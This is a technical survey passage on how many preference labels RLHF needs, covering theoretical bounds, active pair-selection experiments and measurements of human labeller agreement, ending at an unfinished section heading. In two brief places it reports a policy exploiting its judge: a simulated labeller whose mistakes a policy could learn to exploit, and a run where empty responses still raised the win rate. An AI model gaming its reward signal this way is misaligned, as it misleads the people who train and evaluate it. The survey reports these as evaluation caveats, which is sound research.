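When a language model serves as a reward model, a bound of order d/ε² gives very different label counts depending on whether d is the number of features or the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 410,000 labels. Setting d to the model's 7 billion parameters instead gives 700 billion. LLaMA 70B has ten times as many parameters but only twice as many features (8,192).

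The parameter count is the wrong number to use because labels only have to determine a function, and many parameter settings can give the same function. The reward r(x) = wx, for example, has one unknown weight. Writing w as a product of 1,000 parameters adds no new functions, so it doesn't increase the number of labels needed. Neural networks have similar redundancies, since reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

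A better measure is the number of reward functions that differ noticeably from each other. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions needed so that every reward function in the class is within ε of at least one of them on every prompt and response. For comparisons, two functions count as the same if their difference depends only on the prompt.

The counting argument shows why log N(ε) matters. If a method always returns a model within ε of the truth, its possible outputs, of which there are at most 2^T, form a collection of the kind just described. Therefore

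T ≥ log₂ N(ε).

A Bradley–Terry label usually carries much less than one bit about small differences between reward functions. If two functions differ by ε in the gap they assign to a pair, a label comparing that pair carries at most ε²/8. When many functions are this close together, finding the right one takes on the order of log N(ε)/ε² labels.

For rewards that are linear in d features, log N(ε) is proportional to d, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the feature vectors fill the unit ball, N(ε) lies between (1/ε)^d and (1 + 2/ε)^d. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, log₂ N(ε) is between about 13,600 and 18,000. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in every comparison, so they don't count towards d.

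These figures assume that developers train only the last layer. Training the whole network also changes the features, so the class contains more functions. Its covering number is then hard to calculate, and neither 4,096 nor 7 billion is the right value for d.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that log N(ε) also governs policy training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. For small ε and β, every method needs, on some Bradley–Terry problem, at least order

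log N(ε) · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

labels. Two batches come close to this when the reference policy covers the responses well. Labellers first compare responses from the reference policy, and the developer uses these labels to fit a reward model and an intermediate policy. They then compare responses from the intermediate policy, and the developer fits the final reward model to both batches.

The first batch needs order D² · log N/β² labels and the second needs order log N/(βε). Here D² is the largest ratio between the squared difference of two reward functions on any one response and their average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. D² appears only in the first batch, so poor coverage (a large D²) adds to the total number of labels instead of multiplying it. With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two batches are about the same size. Both batches also contain a factor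 that grows exponentially with the reward range. The hard case in the lower bound can have very poor coverage, so the two theorems don't match on every problem.

### Ten thousand prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each. If the rewards are unrelated, labels on one prompt give no information about another. The developer can fix the reward of one response per prompt at 0, which leaves 15 unknown rewards per prompt, or 150,000 in total. If each lies between −1 and 1, ten evenly spaced values are enough to approximate it to within 0.1, so log₂ N(0.1) is about 150,000 × log₂ 10, or 498,000.

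Now suppose all the rewards are weighted sums of the same 100 features, with weights and features in the unit ball. Only the 100 weights are unknown. The table below compares the two cases, using the earlier approximation that the typical error is 2√(d/T) when most pairs are close to ties.

| | Unrelated rewards | 100 shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers | 150,000 | 100 |
| log₂ N(0.1) | about 498,000 | at most 439 |
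| log₂ of the number of possible rankings | 442,500 | at most 1,487 |
| Labels for a typical error of 0.1 | 60 million | 40,000 |
| The same with 20,000 prompts | 120 million | 40,000 |

The third row gives the number of ways to rank the 16 responses to every prompt. With shared features, each pair of responses defines one plane through the origin in the space of weights, and 1.2 million such planes divide a 100-dimensional space into at most 2^1,487 regions.

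With shared features, 40,000 labels average four per prompt, out of 120 possible pairs. Adding prompts doesn't increase the number of labels needed, as long as the same 100 features still determine the rewards and the labelled pairs cover those features.

If the features don't determine the rewards, some error remains no matter how many labels the developer collects. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves a bound for linear reward models in which this error is proportional to the distance between the true reward and the closest function in the class. A small class of reward models needs few labels but may not contain a good approximation of the true reward.

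The same analysis compares reward modelling with direct preference optimisation. The relevant dimension is the number of reward features for reward modelling and the number of policy features for direct preference optimisation. When labels are scarce and the reward has fewer features than the policy, the bounds favour fitting a reward model first.

### Searching over policies directly

Some methods skip the reward model. They change the parameters of the policy slightly, compare the outputs before and after, and keep moving in the direction that labellers prefer. The search space is the set of parameter vectors, the method can choose any point in it, and the objective is the average reward. The optimisation theorems apply most directly to this case, where d is the number of parameters the method adjusts.

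The number of comparisons quickly becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues' bound for estimating one gradient is of order d²/ε³ under smooth comparisons when curvature changes gradually. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about 17 billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

Labellers also compare individual outputs rather than whole policies. Suppose the current policy always writes responses with a reward of 0, while a changed policy writes responses with a reward of 0.5 90% of the time and −10 otherwise. The changed policy has a lower average reward, −0.55, but a labeller who never errs prefers its response in 90% of comparisons. Ranking-based methods with a guarantee of order d/ε² avoid this problem by assuming that the oracle ranks whole policies by their average reward without error. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*,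 Zhang and Ying (2025) point out that ordinary preference labels don't meet this assumption.

The paper's own method samples N pairs of outputs at each step, with one output in each pair from the current policy and the other from a randomly changed version. M labellers compare each pair, and the method uses the known link function to convert the win frequency into a reward difference. The average of these differences estimates the slope in the direction of the change, and the method uses this estimate to update the policy. In the example, the average would be close to −0.55, so the method would move away from the changed policy.

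For S steps and policies that write one response per prompt, their bound is of order

d/S + d^1.5/√N + d²/√M,

ignoring a logarithmic factor. To bring every term down to ε, the method needs d/ε steps, d³/ε² pairs per step and d⁴/ε² labellers per pair. The total is d⁸/ε⁵ labels, or 10 trillion for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. This is only an upper bound, so better methods or analyses may need far fewer.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, also give a method that doesn't need the link function. Labellers compare batches of outputs, and the method uses only which batch the majority prefers. In the example, a batch of 20 outputs from the changed policy contains at least one bad response 88% of the time, and its average reward is then below 0. Labellers who judge averages accurately would therefore usually reject the changed policy.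 The bound includes a term for differences between policies that labellers can't detect. This term shrinks with larger batches, but not with more comparisons of batches of the same size.

### How structure lowers the cost

If only a few parameters matter at each point, a method can find the direction of the gradient with far fewer comparisons. Suppose at most s of the d slopes are nonzero. Each comparison along a random direction gives the sign of one weighted sum of the slopes, and on the order of s · log(2d/s) signs are enough to approximate the gradient's direction well. For d = 7 billion and s = 1,000, this is about 16,500 comparisons, ignoring constants.

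*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in a method called ComPO. Its oracle rates a changed model as better if the average log-probability of the chosen responses rises and that of the rejected responses falls. The oracle calculates this from stored preference labels, so queries take computing time but no new labels.

The convergence theorem assumes that a single objective f explains all the oracle's answers, which is often impossible. Suppose three parameter settings A, B and C give the chosen response log-probabilities of −10, −9 and −8, and the rejected response −10, −8 and −9. Moving between A and either B or C changes both log-probabilities in the same direction, so the oracle rates neither setting as better, and f must have the same value at all three. But moving from B to C raises the chosen response's log-probability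 and lowers the rejected one's, so f must be lower at C than at B.

The practical version of ComPO also departs from the theorem by changing only the output layer and testing 1,600 to 1,800 random directions per step. Using ComPO for the pairs that the reference model separates least well, rather than direct preference optimisation on all pairs, raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.6% to 35.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the same measure from 24.1% to 26.2% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 14.4% to 10.5%.

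Another possibility is that the objective varies only within k of the d dimensions. El Bakkali, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse a method that tries a random step and takes it if the oracle prefers the new point. The part of the step outside those k dimensions doesn't affect the objective, so the search behaves as if the space had only k dimensions. If each answer is right with probability at least p, order

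k / ((p − 1/2)² ε²)

comparisons bring the average gradient length down to ε. For k = 10, p = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, this is 16,000, ignoring constants, whether d is 100 or 7 billion. The step size in this theorem depends on k. A searcher who doesn't know k can leave it out of the step size, and the bound then grows as k² but still doesn't depend on d. If the objective also varies slightly in other dimensions, part of the error bound doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

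El Bakkali and colleagues prove a bound of order k²/ε⁴ for answers that become less reliable near ties. The bound assumes that labellers report a degree of confidence that is close to zero when two options are nearly equal. Labellers who have to pick a winner give the same kind of answer whether they are guessing or certain. With such one-bit Bradley–Terry labels, the same proof gives a weaker bound of order k³/ε⁶. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k³/ε⁶ is a billion, while k²/ε⁴ is a million.

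### Which theorems transfer

In the following table, "in part" means that a bound applies only to some reward classes or only to direct policy search.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Does preference labelling meet them? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: at least log₂ M queries | One-bit answers | Yes, if labellers only pick a winner | Fully, but often loose |
| Best of K responses: at least K − 1 queries | Unrelated responses, no ties | Rarely, because responses share features | In part |
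| Active ranking: order d log n queries on average | Exact answers, known features, one pair at a time | No | Not at all |
| Smooth convex lower bound, d · min{d, √A}, in Richtárik and Mahran | Class contains the hard quadratics | Depends on the reward class | In part |
| Smooth convex upper bound, d√A, in Richtárik and Mahran | Exact answers, freely constructed points | No | Not at all |
| Noisy lower bound, d/ε², in Jamieson and colleagues | Smooth comparisons, class contains the bowls | Depends on the features | In part |
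| Noisy lower bound, d²/ε², from Shamir and Kumagai | Class contains functions that differ only near the optimum | Not in general for a fixed set of features | In part |
| Gradient estimation, d²/ε³ or d²/ε⁴, in Chen and colleagues | Small parameter changes cause small reward differences | Not for randomly sampled texts | In part |
| Fixed-data lower bound, Λ²d/ε², from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao | Bradley–Terry labels, linear rewards | Approximately | Fully, where the model holds |
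| Penalised lower bound, log N · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}, in Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Bradley–Terry labels, Kullback–Leibler penalty | Approximately | Fully, where the model holds |
| Policy gradient from labels, in Zhang and Ying | Known link, many independent labels per pair | Possible, but very expensive | In part |
| Random search, k²/ε⁴, in El Bakkali and colleagues | Graded confidence, k relevant dimensions | Not with one-bit labels | Not at all |

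## Experiments on choosing which pairs to label

If a method reaches its target with 20,000 labels, then 20,000 labels are enough for that task and labeller. Experiments can therefore provide evidence about upper bounds, although each one covers only a few cases and query complexity concerns the worst case in a class. An experiment in which active querying needs as many labels as random choice doesn't prove a lower bound, because some other active method might need fewer.

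Reported savings range from more than tenfold to none.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated labeller

The largest saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Google DeepMind. The policy is a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, and there are 200,000 training prompts. The simulated labeller is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores two responses and draws the winner according to the Bradley–Terry model.

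The measure of success is the win rate, which is the average probability over 1,000 further prompts that the simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

The team compared four algorithms:

1. Offline training collects all labels on responses from the starting policy, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
2. Periodic training works in rounds. After every 25,600 labels, it retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
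3. Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them, drawn at random.
4. Information-directed exploration is online training with a rule for choosing the two.

The rule uses 100 small networks added to the reward model, each with different random starting weights. Each network estimates a win probability for each of the 120 pairs among the 16 responses, and the rule picks the pair whose probabilities vary most across the networks.

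Disagreement about a reward difference raises the variance of the win probability most when the pair is close to a tie. If half the networks predict a logit of −1 and half predict 1, the win probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.053. Logits of 3 and 5 are equally far apart, but they give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, with a variance of only 0.0004. The rule also avoids pairs for which all the networks predict a tie. For a prompt asking whether a passage about water intake was positive or negative, the lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

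Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Choosing the pairs is only one of several changes that contribute to this reduction in labels.

Periodic and offline training use the same update rule, so comparing them is the easiest way to see the effect of fresh responses. Periodic training does better, but it uses no fresh responses until after 25,600 labels, so this comparison can't isolate their effect at 20,000 labels.

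Online training also changes how the policy learns. The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats another response, minus 1/2. Earlier online methods that used such signals improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. If one response has an 80% chance of beating the other, their signals are 0.3 and −0.3, and a nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.35 and −0.25. This slightly favours the responses that the policy already writes. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also deals with the collapse, but both give lower win rates. The online algorithm also trains the policy partly on the best- and worst-scoring of the 16 responses, while offline training uses random pairs.

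Comparing the third and fourth algorithms best isolates the effect of active querying, because both use fresh responses and the same policy updates. Information-directed exploration has a larger output network in its reward model, but the team found that a larger one didn't help the other algorithms. They conclude that online learning and choosing pairs by uncertainty each produce large gains. The tenfold figure measures both together, so the saving from choosing pairs alone is smaller.

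The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. The team fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the curves for offline training and information-directed exploration, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted to each curve. According to these fits, offline training would need a billion labels to match a million actively chosen ones. That is 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts.

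The projection is very sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The worst-case bounds for linear rewards don't support a gap that keeps widening, because the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε² whether the data is fixed or actively chosen.

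The same simulated labeller supplies the labels and measures the win rate, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would also score well. The simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but human labellers may not.

### No consistent saving without a reward model

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. The study used an online form of direct preference optimisation, in which the current policy writes the responses and is trained directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The four language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. The labellers were again models, ranging from a weak reward model called DeBERTa to versions of GPT-5, and the judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate against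 the starting policy.

Their active method has two steps. It first selects the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy considers each of its own responses improbable. Among these prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made more likely. The following table shows some of the average win rates over three runs:

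| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, and active choice had it in the other 10. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Random choice had the higher average in all six combinations that used the GPT-5 judges.

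The active method also took about 20 times as long as random choice, at 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating compared with 9. If people did the labelling, three minutes of computing might still cost less than a few labels, but the extra time is wasted if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Active choice sometimes prevented a collapse in benchmark accuracy. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random choice lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 points under DeBERTa. With active choice, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable. However, on general instructions under DeBERTa, active choice lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random choice raised it by 1.1.

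These collapses also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the win rate rose above 70% because the judge usually rated an empty response above the starting policy's response.

The paper tests only one active rule, so it can't show that active querying fails in general. It also compares the methods at a fixed number of labels. If both had stopped improving by then, their final win rates could be the same even if one method needed far fewer labels to get there.

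### Pairs with large gaps

Theorems on learning reward weights favour pairs that are close to a tie, but direct preference optimisation seems to benefit from pairs that are far from one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine selection rules on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty language models each wrote a response to every prompt, and a language model acted as the labeller. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train both a policy, by direct preference optimisation, and a reward model.

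The next table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2. The team estimates that differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second could be due to chance.

| How the rule chooses the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
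| Most uncertain win probability | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For training the policy, the two rules that select pairs with large gaps (fourth and fifth rows) gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match a full dataset chosen without these rules. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave worse results than random choice for the policy and no better results, within the margin of error, for the reward model.

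Melikidze and colleagues suggest that larger gaps give a clearer training signal. Rules designed to find the best response often compare two strong responses, and the policy learns little from being pushed away from the slightly weaker one.

The rule in the last row of the table uses no preference labels. It pairs responses from Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best average score for policies, mostly because of a high score on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, so good results on these benchmarks don't require learning much about a labeller's preferences. The same data produced by far the weakest reward model in the table.

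Selecting prompts can have a similar effect. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use an existing reward model to score several responses to each prompt and compute a win probability for every pair. A prompt has high preference variance if many of these probabilities are far from 1/2. They prove that when the probabilities come from the policy's own implicit rewards, the size of the training step in direct preference optimisation is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 divides the bound by 10. In their experiment with UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the full dataset.

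The improvement from using only the selected prompts must come from how the training method handles the other 90%. The full dataset includes all of the selected prompts' labels, so a learner that made the best use of its data would do at least as well with the full set. The 10% figure also leaves out the data needed to train the reward model that selects the prompts.

### Tests that measure the reward model

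Actively choosing which pairs to label usually gives at least a modest advantage when the goal is an accurate reward model. Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which favours pairs whose order is still uncertain, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small Gemma 2 model fixed and trained only a linear output layer on its features, which is close to the setting of the theorems. Each round added 50 labels, and they repeated the experiment 50 times with different training and test sets.

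Their greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other active methods. Choosing pairs by D-optimal design worked well early on but then improved little. Always choosing the pair closest to a tie started slowly but nearly caught up later. The greedy rule combines the two criteria and did well throughout.

They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals include zero.

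A third test, on artificial data, shows why closeness to a tie isn't enough for choosing pairs. The pool had 60 pairs with clear winners and 40 near-ties, in 15 dimensions. Besides the true weights, the near-ties all depended on the same single direction. The method that always chose the pair closest to a tie used most of its labels on these 40 pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice. Zhao and Jun's experimental-design method settled the most, but they used a practical variant with only 75 labels in its first stage, so this result doesn't test the theorem's constants.

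The way a reward model represents uncertainty can matter more than the choice of pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and turning a pen in a robotic hand. Each method started with 8 labels and then received 60 more, for pairs chosen either at random or by how much information their labels were expected to give. The labels were artificial, and about 5–15% were wrong.

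The score was the average fit to held-out preferences over the course of learning. Active choice raised it significantly for three of the five methods, with the largest gain, 0.12, for an ensemble of five networks. The score fell slightly for dropout. The paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty about a small number of combinations of network weights, gained only 0.01, which could be due to chance. But when both methods used random pairs, it scored about 0.16 higher than the ensemble, so switching from the ensemble to this method helped more than actively choosing pairs for the ensemble.

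Choosing pairs by the disagreement in an ensemble is an old idea, and Zhou and Biyik trace its use with neural reward models to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Of the three rules Zhou and Biyik tested, only the expected-information rule did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

Active selection has also helped with labels that aren't comparisons, such as those used to train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), 256,000 actively selected examples gave consistently better results than the same number chosen at random.

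### Choosing settings for a robot

Labels are especially hard to collect when each option has to be tried physically. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider an assistive robot whose user compares each new control setting with the previous one. The user's preference depends on outcomes such as physical effort, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes a setting will produce. The method therefore has to learn simultaneously how settings affect outcomes and how the user values them.

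They simulated 30 users with eight relevant outcomes and compared three ways of choosing the next setting. The target was to predict held-out preferences with an error rate of at most 10%. These are the numbers of queries needed, read off the average learning curves:

| Choice of the next setting | Queries |
|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Information-based | 563 |
| Boundary-based | 413 |

The information-based rule picks the setting whose comparison is expected to reveal most about the user's reward function. The boundary-based rule also looks one step ahead, but it considers a group of other settings that may be nearly tied with the current one and picks the trial expected to most reduce uncertainty about the whole group. At two minutes per query, this rule would save 18 hours compared with random choice.

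Most of the queries are needed to rank near-ties correctly. When the test included only pairs with a reward gap of at least 0.08, the boundary-based rule needed about 50 queries instead of 413.

The ranking of the three rules also depends on the number of outcomes. At the highest number tested, the information-based rule needed more queries than random choice, while the boundary-based rule kept its advantage. Park and Collins think that in many dimensions the information-based rule tends to choose pairs from regions with little data, where plausible reward functions disagree only because nothing constrains them. All of these results come from simulated users, and the method has not yet been tried on people.

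### Why the results differ

The following table compares the main experiments:

| Experiment | Source of the options | Favoured pairs | What the labels train | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy | Disputed winner | Reward model, which trains the policy | Higher win rate |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Large margin, on high-entropy prompts | Policy | No consistent gain |
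| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 fixed models | Large plausible gap | Policy or reward model | Large gain for policies, smaller for reward models |
| Zhao and Jun | Stored pairs | Uncertain order | Output layer of a reward model | Higher accuracy |
| Zhou and Biyik | Stored robot movements | Informative answer | Reward model | Gain for three of five methods |
| Park and Collins | New control settings | Near-ties | Reward model and model of outcomes | 413 queries instead of 958 |

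The results disagree partly because their baselines differ. The tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues is relative to offline training, in which the starting policy generates all the responses. The random baseline of Oh and colleagues uses fresh responses from the current policy, so it includes one of the main advantages of online training. The comparable figure for Asghari and colleagues would be the saving over their online algorithm with random pairs.

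The selection rules also have different aims. Oh and colleagues tested a rule whose first step uses entropy, which measures the policy's uncertainty about what to write, not about what the labeller prefers. A prompt that allows many equally good phrasings has high entropy, but comparing those phrasings teaches the policy little. The second step picks the pairs for which the policy's implicit rewards already predict a clear winner. If those predictions are right, the labels reveal less about the weights than labels on near-ties with the same feature contrast would. Oh and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against rules that select uncertain pairs.

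Pairs with a large gap can still be informative, because they often have a large feature contrast too, which can make up for the more predictable answer. The best rule for reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment selects the pairs whose gap could plausibly be largest, so it can also select pairs about which the model is very uncertain.

Almost the same rule succeeded in one experiment and failed in another, possibly because the candidate pools differed. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain win probability, as in the second row of Melikidze and colleagues' results, is close to the criterion that Asghari and colleagues use. Sixteen responses from a single policy often include near-duplicates like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a random pair can easily waste a label. Responses from 30 different models usually differ more, which makes random pairs more useful. Neither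 paper tests this explanation directly. Oh and colleagues argue that a policy's own responses are already so informative that random choice is hard to improve on. The gain over random pairs in the DeepMind experiment counts against this as a general rule, because those responses also came from the current policy.

A separate reward model changes which pairs are worth labelling. In direct preference optimisation, the labelled pair is itself the training example, so it has to contain a good response to imitate and a bad one to avoid. With a reward model, a label on two mediocre responses can make the scores of many other responses more accurate. To learn the preferences, Asghari and colleagues ask the labeller about the pair whose winner is most disputed. They then also train the policy on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. The best version they found without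 a reward model did better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm with one.

The number of labels saved also depends on how success is measured. Zhou and Biyik found clear differences in how well the reward models predicted preferences, but the policies trained on the actively learned models performed about equally well. A method can need far fewer labels to reach a given accuracy but just as many to reach a given policy performance, especially if the remaining errors are on near-ties that hardly affect the policy.

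All the measured savings are consistent with the lower bounds, which allow methods to differ by large constant factors. The fixed-data bound of Zhu and colleagues also grows with the square of the coverage coefficient, so fresh responses that cut this coefficient to about a third would lower the bound about tenfold.

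## What human labelling data show about noise

The simulated labeller in the DeepMind experiment drew every answer independently from the Bradley–Terry model. People's answers may not be independent or follow that model. To find out, researchers need labels on the same pair from several people, or from one person at different times. Many datasets have no such repeated labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several datasets and lists PRISM and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses as having one labeller per prompt.

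### How often labellers agree

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People who compared 300 pairs of responses for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, agreed almost 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, while random answers would give 50%.

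Disagreement also depends on the instructions labellers receive. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, three people judged each pair. Better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closeness in quality affects how often people disagree. They asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to a sample of 50 questions, with six answers per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders, and they disagreed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones.

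The highest published agreement figures come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected labels on more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 people, with three to five labellers per pair. It reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857 for multilingual prompts to 0.897 for code, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more heavily. These figures are raised by filtering, because they were calculated after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five labellers chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so this filter would turn pure chance into perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme in HelpSteer3 because it offers six grades of preference.

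Agreement is much lower without filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two earlier datasets. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four labellers per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Labellers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs with nothing stronger than slight preferences.

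### From agreement to bits

Suppose two labellers err independently and each is right with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

At an agreement rate of a = 0.73, each labeller is right about 84% of the time. By the capacity formula for noisy answers, each label carries at most 0.36 bits. The table applies the same conversion to the newer figures. Its last column gives the lower bound on the number of labels needed to sort 16 responses with 95% probability, which is 115 at a = 0.73.

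| Study | Agreement | Each labeller right | Bits per label | Labels to sort 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, easy pairs | 85.5% | 92% | 0.60 | 70 |
| *TaP* | 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 85 |
| Feng and colleagues, hard pairs | 66.8% | 79% | 0.26 | 162 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 67% | 0.09 | 473 |

These figures are rough, partly because the labellers in the first three rows could also call a tie. The number of repetitions needed for majority voting is proportional to 1/(2a − 1), so it is five times as high at 56% agreement as at 80%.

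A bigger problem is that very different kinds of noise can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and labellers toss a coin on the other 54%. They then agree 73% of the time, as before. But a label now gives one bit of information on an obvious pair and none on the rest, an average of 0.46 bits. Collecting more votes on the coin-toss pairs doesn't help to identify a winner.

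Or suppose that labellers are right 84% of the time on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10% a misleading feature, such as length, makes each of them wrong 84% of the time. Two labellers still agree 73% of the time. A single label is now right 77% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 90% of the time. Adding more labellers cannot raise this above 90%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading pairs.

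### Asking the same person again

The most direct test for persistent errors comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on a chatbot's memories of them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

So much of the noise isn't persistent. If the two answers were independent draws, 68% agreement would mean that a person gives their more common answer 80% of the time. Repetition can average out this kind of noise, at least if the labeller has had time to forget the first answer.

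Participants who had called one response "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". This is what smooth comparisons predict, and it implies that a slight preference takes about 2.8 times as many answers to settle as a strong one. The sample is small, so the overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The study also counts a tie on the second occasion as a change, which exaggerates the noise.

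Ratings of single responses show similar instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The PluriHarms prompts were similar but not identical, and some differed in how harmful they were, so not every gap there is an inconsistency. Ratings can also drift without affecting comparisons, because a person who rates more strictly one day may still put two responses in the same order.

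People can be much more consistent when the question is more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again later, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point.

A repeat test can't show that the repeated answers are right. Someone who always picks the longer response passes it perfectly.

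### Errors that labellers share

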